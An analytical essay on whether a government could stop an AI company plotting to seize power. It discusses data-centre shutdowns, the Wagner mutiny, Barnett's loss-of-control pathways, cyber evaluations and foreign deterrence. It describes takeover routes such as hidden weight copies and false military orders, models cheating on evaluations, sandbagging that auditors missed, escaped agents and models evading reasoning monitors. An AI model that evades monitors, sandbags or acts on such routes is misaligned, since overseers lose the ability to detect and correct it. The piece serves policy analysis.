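Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX through its AI business, xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Nearly 800,000 average American homes use that much electricity. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, the site could run about 470,000 chips.

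Shutting down a site like this would take more than one step. The company has large batteries, as well as gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, so agents would also have to disconnect the batteries and shut off the gas. SpaceX also owns Starlink, a satellite internet network, so cutting the fibre might not take the site offline.

The grid operator would also need some warning before agents shut down a large data centre. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switch to backup supplies all at once, and operators had to step in to steady the voltage. Agents could reduce this problem by shutting the site down in stages, but that would give anyone still inside more time to act.

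#### What customers would lose

Closing a site of this size would stop every service that depends on it. If the government also locked a company's cloud accounts, all its models could become unavailable at once. Programmers would lose their coding tools, businesses their customer service agents, and government staff whatever they had built on the company's models. Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models for 18 days in June 2026, but they could still use its older ones.

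Many customers could switch to a rival, some of them within hours. But the rivals would need enough spare chips to serve them all, and software tuned for one model often works badly with another.

Closing the company's data centers might mostly interrupt ordinary work, because the plot may be using only a small share of the chips. Agents could try to isolate only the suspicious cluster, but they would have to trust the company's engineers to identify the right one. Officials would probably close everything if they feared the engineers' answer was wrong, though they might close too little if they were more worried about the disruption.

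### Whether the premises hold

No frontier AI company has an army, but a plotter needs control over an armed force and does not have to own it. Davidson and colleagues describe how he could get that control through an existing army's AI systems. This danger lies mostly in the future. Amodei said in February 2026 that frontier AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

The police can arrest a chief executive, as long as he is in the country and someone gives the order. Knowing where the data centres are also helps the state, because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI computing power. But this is more useful for stopping the training of a new model than the use of an existing one. Barnett notes that training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single small cluster can run it. Even a site with its own generators needs fuel from outside, so the state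 could still cut its power, though more slowly.

The argument that the state could stop a takeover by force also depends on soldiers obeying orders, which is its weakest point when plotters come from the armed forces. Successful coups usually win over or paralyse the army rather than defeat it, leaving superior force useless to whoever officially commands it. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB and had tanks in Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha commando unit would not storm the Russian parliament building.

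Soldiers hesitate to fire on other soldiers, but an American agent ordered to arrest a chief executive would have much less reason to disobey, because the executive isn't a colleague and a judge's warrant makes the agent's duty clear. The greater danger is that nobody gives the order, or that it arrives alongside conflicting ones. Smith suggests that AI agents could send military units false messages saying they are under attack. A unit that gets two contradictory orders, both apparently genuine, may well stay in barracks until somebody sorts them out, and that delay may be enough for a plot to succeed.

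#### Forces that use the company's models

According to Small Wars Journal, the US military's advantage increasingly depends on AI for combining intelligence, missile defence, cyber operations and logistics. If the company under suspicion supplies that AI, the effect on the state's monopoly on force depends on what the company does.

- *Drones.* The company might be able to ground them, or turn them on the people sent to stop it, if they take instructions from its models.
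- *Planning.* A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could warn him of a raid that officials had used it to plan.
- *Communications.* Units that lose contact with their commanders can't coordinate, and they may not know whether the order to act still stands.

Control of a communications network has already put a company's owner in a position to affect a military operation. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the whole front. The failure was an accident, but it showed how much an army at war can depend on one supplier.

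The government's dependence on the company's models would matter much less at the start of a plot than after the company had gained control of weapons, because a raid in San Francisco is far simpler than a war. FBI agents need cars, radios and a warrant to arrest one man, and they can plan the operation on paper.

### The Wagner mutiny

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private Russian mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with close ties to President Putin, had founded the company in 2014. Private military companies are illegal in Russia, but the government found Wagner useful and let it operate. Putin said afterwards that the state "fully funds" it, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 27, 2023* (2023) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

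#### What officials knew

By 2023 Wagner had tanks and air defences and had done much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of starving his men of ammunition. On 10 June the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his control of Wagner. He seems to have begun planning the mutiny then. The advance notice gave him a reason to hurry, as it had the Turkish officers who expected to lose their posts.

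American intelligence agencies watched Wagner collect equipment and ammunition for weeks before its mutiny. Russia's security services warned Putin at least two or three days before it began, according to a Washington Post account cited in The Moscow Times' *Putin Appeared Paralyzed in First Hours of Wagner Mutiny* (2023). Western officials told the Wall Street Journal that Prigozhin had planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov on a visit to southern Russia, and that he started early because the security services had learned of the plan.

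Kremlin sources told the Russian news site Meduza that officials had discussed Prigozhin in meetings and concluded there was no risk of an armed revolt. When he announced one, they thought he was bluffing to win concessions, even though he had been threatening his superiors in public for months.

#### The march

On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin accused the Defence Ministry of a missile strike on his men, which it denied. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 23, 2023* (2023) records that he said he had 25,000 fighters ready, then insisted that this was a "march for justice", not a coup. The authorities opened a criminal case against him and put security forces in Moscow and Rostov-on-Don on alert.

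By the next morning Prigozhin's men had surrounded the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, which was helping to run the war in Ukraine. He appeared on video in its courtyard with a deputy defence minister, demanding to see Shoigu and Gerasimov. Other Wagner troops drove north on the motorway to Moscow. Russian guards at one checkpoint surrendered. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2023*, Stepanenko, Hird and colleagues (2023) confirmed from video that a column had come within about 330 kilometres of Moscow by early evening. Unverified reports put some fighters 95 kilometres away.

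The columns looked stronger than they were. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 25, 2023* (Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues, 2023) cites Russian claims that the four columns had a total of about 1,040 vehicles and other pieces of equipment, mostly ordinary trucks, cars and buses. The first column had nine tanks. Military bloggers put the number of men at up to 4,000. Bailey and colleagues think this force would have struggled to occupy Moscow or fight the regular army for long.

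#### Why force did not stop it

The state did use some force. Helicopters attacked the column, and Wagner may have shot down as many as seven of them and one larger aircraft, killing at least 13 airmen. Crews also dug up the motorway, and troops prepared a defensive line along a river south of Moscow.

Nobody fought Wagner's column on the ground. Stepanenko and colleagues saw no sign that the National Guard, whose job is to deal with internal threats, engaged it. Chechen units set out to confront the mutineers but never reached them. Most of the army's reserves were in Ukraine, and many of the troops left at home were conscripts.

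Putin denounced the mutiny as treason on television that morning, but he gave no orders for most of the day, according to anonymous Ukrainian and European officials quoted in the Washington Post. They also said the authorities did little beyond strengthening security at the Kremlin and other sites, Fox News reports in *Putin is still ‘very much frightened’ by Prigozhin’s actions*. These officials had an interest in making Putin look weak, but CIA director William Burns also said that Russian decision-makers "appeared to be adrift" for much of the mutiny, as AlterNet's *'Paralysis on all levels'* reports.

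#### The settlement

Prigozhin seems to have hoped that part of the army would join him, but few soldiers did. Around midday on 24 June he tried to reach the Kremlin, and Putin refused to speak to him. The president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, then negotiated a deal under which Prigozhin would go to Belarus, prosecutors would drop the charges, and some of his fighters would sign contracts with the ministry. The mutiny ended that evening, about a day after it began. On 23 August Prigozhin and other Wagner leaders died when their plane crashed north-west of Moscow. The Kremlin denied responsibility.

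### What carries over to a company without troops

Prigozhin's mutiny fits the sceptics' prediction in one way. He had tanks, public fame and thousands of experienced fighters, and he still couldn't win without the regular army. An AI company with only lawyers and security guards would be in a far weaker position.

What happened during Wagner's mutiny weakens the sceptics' case. Russia had far more force, several days' warning and a known enemy on a known road, yet for a whole day it mostly didn't use that force. The guards who surrendered and the units that stayed out of the way may have been unsure what their leaders wanted. If so, Wagner advanced about 700 kilometres mainly because they hesitated, and a company could benefit from similar hesitation without tanks. Officials would have even less to react to in a plot without troops, because they would see no column on a motorway to show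 that it had started.

Russia also differed from the United States in that its army was fighting a major war and almost every decision waited for one man's approval. The FBI can arrest someone for a federal crime without an order from the president, though he could tell it to stop.

The Kremlin helped create the Wagner Group and paid for it because a private force was useful. By the time officials tried to bring it under control, its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had the means to resist. A government that lets one AI company run its weapons or communications could make the same mistake, even if the company has no soldiers.

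The Russian state also chose to bargain. Its deal left Prigozhin free, and Putin received him in the Kremlin five days after the mutiny. Prigozhin lived for 60 days after the deal and could do little in that time because he had lost most of his army, but in the earlier example a chief executive with a private model needed only 60 days. An American president might also be tempted to bargain, since a chief executive under suspicion could offer him the company's best model in return for leniency.

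## How more capable AI could put a company beyond reach

By the time the Kremlin tried to bring Wagner under control, the group had tanks. No AI company had anything comparable in December 2026, and an American government with good evidence could almost certainly arrest a company's leaders and close its data centres. This advantage may shrink, because models can do more without human help every few months, while police forces, courts and armies change slowly. If this goes on for long enough, a company could become too powerful to stop before officials decide to act.

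### What could mark the point of no return

If the chief executive has put copies of his best model's weights on computers abroad, or on computers that officials don't know about, a raid on the company doesn't end the plot. But the copies wouldn't give him control of a country. Someone would still have to find chips, pay for them and give the model instructions, unless the model could do all this itself.

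Armed forces could become unable to operate without the company's AI. Commanders would hesitate to disconnect a supplier if their communications or missile defences would fail without it. The Defense Department took 220 days to replace Claude, but it could have fought without Claude. Officials can see this dependence coming because they sign the contracts.

A company with a decisive lead in cyber operations could break into government networks faster than officials could repair them. It might then read investigators' messages, send false orders or disable the systems officials need to respond. Officials might not learn of the lead until the company used it.

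A jump in capability that nobody outside the company knows of could give the company a lead in cyber operations, or help it hide copies of its model, while officials were still preparing for the weaker model they had tested. The jump wouldn't stop a raid by itself.

### Barnett's pathways

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. In a 2026 paper, he describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He imagines a system in which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power, move AI chips into monitored data centres and verify that other states do the same. He sorts the pathways into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

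| Group | Pathways, with Barnett's rating | Relevance to one company plotting against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Losing track of existing chips (difficult); losing track of new chips (difficult); companies or states defeating the monitoring (reversible) | Matters if the company hides chips or tampers with the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Training spread over many small sites (difficult); better algorithms (almost impossible); new kinds of AI (almost impossible); failure of limits on research (difficult) | The company could do more with fewer chips |
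| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs by itself (all almost impossible) | Applies directly |
| Politics | Dependence on AI (difficult); influence of AI companies (reversible); states refusing inspection (reversible); weak enforcement (reversible); geopolitical change (difficult) | Dependence, influence and weak enforcement matter most; the others concern relations between states |

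Models are hard to take back because they are easy to copy. Training a large model puts copies of it on many chips, and engineers save more copies along the way. Barnett adds that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. If a dangerous model could also run by itself and copy itself to new servers, governments might need extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but he doubts that even these would be enough.

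Gains from better algorithms are also hard to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. In two years, the same training would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Officials could still easily find a site with 11,000 chips, but they would struggle to find 28, which would fit in a cupboard.

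The paper is about restraining AI development everywhere. Stopping one disloyal company is easier in some ways, because the state doesn't need China's agreement. It also doesn't have to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone, as long as the plotters can't use the copies that remain.

But officials facing a plot might have only weeks, whereas the governments Barnett describes could spend years tracking chips and negotiating inspections. He also rates company influence as reversible, which assumes that voters and officials can still push back. He mentions one documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. A government could pass a law in response, but not if the company's allies already controlled the government.

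Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model can start building dangerous successors by itself.

### What cyber tests show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI can't yet tell whether this is a new, faster trend. The longest task in its set takes an expert only 12 hours, so the newest models are close to the limit of what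 the set can measure.

AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome, and it estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to do so. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10. The later version also completed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, that no earlier model had completed. Officials who tested only the first version would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's model would be a few weeks later.

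On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the same level in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts on one internal test of recently disclosed flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

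*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware, carried out with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 34.

These results are weaker evidence about an attack on a government that defends itself:

- AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defenders. The model starts with access to the network and loses nothing by setting off alarms. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.
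- Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. GPT-6.2 Astra also left the 15 hardest challenges unsolved.
- Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. It succeeded in 52 per cent of Irregular's tests of this skill, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A plotter who wants to stay inside government networks for months would need this skill most.
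- Some scores may be too high. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

OpenAI's "well-protected systems" and Irregular's "fully hardened targets" seem hard to reconcile, probably because the two organisations mean different levels of protection. OpenAI based its decision partly on attacks against a hardened browser and operating system, and a government's most sensitive networks have more protection than either.

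The tests may also understate the danger. AISI limits how much computing power a model may use on the shorter tasks, and says the limit lowers the scores. Someone plotting to seize power also wouldn't submit their best model for testing.

The tests show that a company could probably break into many poorly defended organisations, but not that it could disable a government. To do that, it would have to get into many systems at about the same time, understand them well enough to control them and keep control while officials fought back, and none of the tests measures whether it could.

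### How AI research could shorten the warning

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as in 2021–2025.

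Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from a similar Anthropic figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Anthropic staff who use its best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

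METR tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

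Outsiders can't easily check how much AI is speeding up a company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but a company with something to hide could give it too.

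#### The gap between internal and public models

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three unreleased models better than any the public had seen. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

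METR had estimated a similar gap earlier in the year. In February and March, the best public models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half 80 per cent of the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR thought the companies' internal models could probably manage three to four hours. On that estimate, an official who judged the companies by their public models would have underestimated them by a factor of two or more.

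Anthropic also described its progress differently in public and in private. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. The difference is small, and Anthropic invited METR to check the claim. But a government with only the public version would have been less worried than the company was.

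#### What a faster pace does to a plot

In the earlier example, the chief executive keeps a model private from January to October. In that time, his researchers would make nine months of progress that outsiders hadn't seen at the old pace, or the equivalent of 18 months at twice that pace. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a model nine months newer could handle tasks almost four times as long.

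More capable AI could also shorten a plot. Suppose a 60-day plot consists of 40 days improving the model and 20 days using it. If research went twice as fast, the plot would take 40 days, and at three times the speed about 33. The government would still need as long as before to detect and stop it, so officials would have 20 to 27 fewer days to react. Steps that need factories, construction or other people's agreement wouldn't speed up nearly as much.

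If AI research became fully automated, the effect could be much larger. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models that predict, within months, as much progress as many years would bring at the current rate. A 30-day review before release might then finish after the company had replaced the AI model under review.

Investigators' evidence might also become less reliable. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the model's written reasoning, according to the company's report as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a government searched a company's logs for evidence of a plot, the model might have left some of its reasoning out of them.

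### Why a runaway acceleration doesn't seem to have begun

Doubling the pace of research does not necessarily start a self-sustaining acceleration, in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did, even if people contribute no more. There is fairly good evidence that such an acceleration had not begun by the autumn of 2026.

In June, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." METR, which had access to unreleased data, reached a similar conclusion in November. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Researchers remained in control and used models mainly as assistants.

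The measured speed-up may also overstate how much AI has changed research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which leaves out much of the judgement of choosing what to work on. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Metavert reports that, on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

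However, METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, and saw some signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This evidence covers only one company, could be out of date within months, and wouldn't reveal whether another company had gone further in secret.

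### Why the state may keep its advantage

#### Access to the same models

The government can often get a company's best models, sometimes before the public does, as the NSA did with Mythos Preview. Officials can use these models to test their own networks and fix the flaws they find, so a company would have to attack with a more capable model.

This reply is much weaker for models the company hasn't handed over. The three internal models in METR's data finished training between July and October. The government might have had access to them by December, but whether it did is not publicly known.

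#### Rivals close behind

A lead in AI doesn't usually last long. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Models whose weights anyone can download are also catching up. In July 2026 AISI found that two of them performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

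If a company turned against the state, the government could therefore probably get help from a rival with a similar model. But a four-month lead would still be twice as long as a 60-day plot. Outsiders can also measure the gap only between models they have seen. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

#### Help for defenders

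Models that find software flaws also help defenders, who can examine their own software before anyone attacks it. A single repair can protect every organisation that uses the program. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article, says a government unit is studying how frontier models could help defend public services. It adds that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use, which applies to defence as much as to attack.

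More capable AI may not improve everyone's security equally. OpenAI tightened its restrictions on GPT-6.2 to keep criminals from misusing it, and admits that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Most defenders therefore get a weaker tool than the company has. An OpenAI programme gives some defenders fuller access, and the government could ask for the same, but the company decides who gets in.

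#### Large, visible data centres

A plotter using AI on a large scale would need many chips, and the sites that hold them are hard to hide. Computing power also affects how well a model attacks. AISI gave Mythos Preview a large budget for simulated attacks and found that the model was still improving when it reached the limit. If the state cut off the main data centres, the company would have fewer agents, and each could do less.

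But the state would have to find nearly all the chips. If a raid missed one chip in a thousand, a plotter with the AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues estimate for 2030 would still have the equivalent of 1,000 to 10 million people. A thousand workers could steal secrets and blackmail officials but probably couldn't run a country, while ten million might be able to.

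## What other governments could see and do

A foreign government might notice a plot that the American government had overlooked, and chips that an American raid missed might be in another country. China has more power over its own AI companies than the United States has over American ones. The European Union and the United Kingdom host little of the frontier industry, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Rival states can spy on a company in California, though they have no legal power over it.

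### China's power over its own companies

The Chinese Communist Party has members inside most large companies. Its rules require a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law obliges the firm to support it. According to official figures, 73 per cent of private companies had one in 2017. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal say over business, but its members answer to party officials outside the firm. An engineer who suspected his chief executive could go to those officials, although the committee's secretary is often a senior manager.

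The state also buys small stakes with special rights, which give it more influence than an ordinary investor would have with the same stake. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them linked to the internet regulator, together took a 1 per cent stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

China's 2023 regulations on generative AI cover services that a company offers to the public but exempt models it uses only internally, a gap similar to the one in American rules. Chinese officials can still act without a specific rule, as they did with Ant Group in 2020.

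Ant ran Alipay, one of China's two main mobile payment services, and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Four regulators summoned him and two executives on 2 November. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then stopped the Hong Kong half of the sale. The whole sale would have raised about $34 billion, a record at the time.

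The halt came only ten days after the speech, but officials had nothing to detect, since Ma had spoken in public and Ant had published a long prospectus. A judge was also unlikely to suspend the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, made the decision himself.

This speed was costly for China. Ant's 2023 share buyback valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the halt. The campaign against technology companies that followed wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. Regulators had a sound reason to worry about Ant, which kept only about 2 per cent of the loans it arranged on its own books and left most of the risk to banks. But the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too, and no independent court examined the officials' motives. A ruler with this much power over every AI company could also use them for his own power grab.

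### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including American ones that sell in Europe. It has four main powers:

- *Information.* It can demand documents and anything else it needs to check that a developer complies.
- *Evaluation.* If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to the source code.
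- *Restriction.* It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- *Fines.* The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, at its annualised revenue of May 2026, that would be about $1.4 billion.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

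On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The new questions came more than two months after the first requests, so a 60-day plot that began in late August would have ended by then.

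The AI Act's reach is also unclear. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the office won't enforce the rules during tests, but they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

A chief executive's private model would fall outside the EU's AI Act until it harmed somebody in Europe. The Act's preamble generally excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as people's rights are unaffected. The European Commission could still ask about related models that the company sells, and could fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission also runs an anonymous reporting channel, which an engineer in the company's Dublin office could use. But its officials can't search a building in San Francisco.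 If they forced the company to withdraw its products from Europe, the chief executive would lose customers but keep his model, as he would under an American export order.

### The UK AI Security Institute

As of autumn 2026, the UK had no law on frontier AI development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the government elected in 2024 promised one, and that the UK lacks both the American government's direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power.

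Britain's advantage is that AISI, whose hacking tests are among the few independent ones, gets models from the leading American companies by agreement, often before release. It could see a dangerous capability months before the Commission could ask about it. But a company can send a weaker model or tell a strong one to underperform, and the institute's own research suggests that testers would struggle to notice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained models to hide some of their abilities, and another team, which could examine the models closely, couldn't reliably identify them. Further training tended to bring out the hidden abilities, but it also made some honest models look suspicious.

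If the institute found signs of a plot in California, it could tell its American counterpart, CAISI. Alternatively, the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, could tell the NSA. Publishing the findings would be riskier, since an accusation based on thin evidence could end the institute's access. British police could do much more about a plot at Google DeepMind, because they could arrest its staff and search its London offices.

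### Foreign spies who notice first

A foreign intelligence service might well learn of a plot before the FBI. It doesn't need probable cause or a judge, and it may already be watching the company to steal its technology. In 2024 American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and intercepted some officials' calls. The same year, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

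Foreign spies would have the same trouble as American officials in telling a plot from an ambitious business plan. They might find it harder, because from abroad a company's secret project can look like a US government one.

An ally that found clear evidence would probably warn Washington. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, the Dutch intelligence service broke into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear and in 2014 warned the Americans that the group was attacking the State Department.

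Warnings between rivals are less reliable. The New York Times reported that American officials did not warn Putin about Wagner's plans in 2023, partly because he might have accused them of organising a coup. When the United States warned Russia of a terrorist attack in March 2024, Putin called the public warnings blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. An American president might react similarly if Beijing told him that the head of a leading US company was a traitor.

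Leaders may dismiss even a credible warning. On 20 June 1991 the mayor of Moscow told the American ambassador that four senior Soviet officials were organising a coup. The ambassador told Gorbachev, who did not take it seriously. Two months later, three of the four were on the committee that tried to remove him.

A rival might also prefer to exploit what it knew. It could blackmail the chief executive, steal the model, or let the United States fall into a crisis. These options make most sense if the rival expects the plot to fail. If it expects the company to win, it has a reason to warn Washington or sabotage the company, because it may soon face an opponent with superhuman AI and no elections or Congress to restrain it.

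### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state which sees a rival making a bid for sole control of superhuman AI would try to stop the project, because it would fear for its survival whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

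The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to disrupt a rival's training runs. It could then launch open cyberattacks on power stations or data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state knows that others could do this, none should expect a secret attempt at dominance to succeed. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states make the steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals verify what they are doing.

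Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds:

- *The trigger is vague.* Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, point out that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that by the time AI is rapidly improving itself it may be too late to react, so states would need earlier and more visible triggers.
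- *Sabotage may only delay a project.* In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that states could reliably destroy AI work spread over many sites. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on enriching uranium.
- *It rewards early attacks.* Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM asks states to strike before anything has happened. The victim may strike back.

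Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence in the Cold War also survived vague red lines.

States would face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed plots as officials at home. If a rival's dominance would be 50 times as bad for a state as the consequences of attacking, including retaliation, a state that weighed only these harms would attack whenever the chance of dominance exceeded 2 per cent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 attacks would hit a project that would not have led to dominance. Nuclear powers would probably suffer very badly from attacking each other, which is one reason why nobody has bombed a data centre to stop a training run.

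The theory fits a company's plot to seize power rather badly. Sabotage works best against large training sites, but a plotter who already has his model needs far fewer chips. An attack would also give him an excuse for secrecy, and the American government might rush to defend the company without knowing about the plot. But a foreign cyberattack, or the investigation that followed, could interrupt a plot that Washington hadn't noticed.

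### The US–China channel on AI incidents

The United States and China need a way to tell each other that they were not behind an attack. On 25 September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue a wider dialogue on risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one says "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one says "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that it was unclear when the channel would start and which kinds of incident would justify a message.

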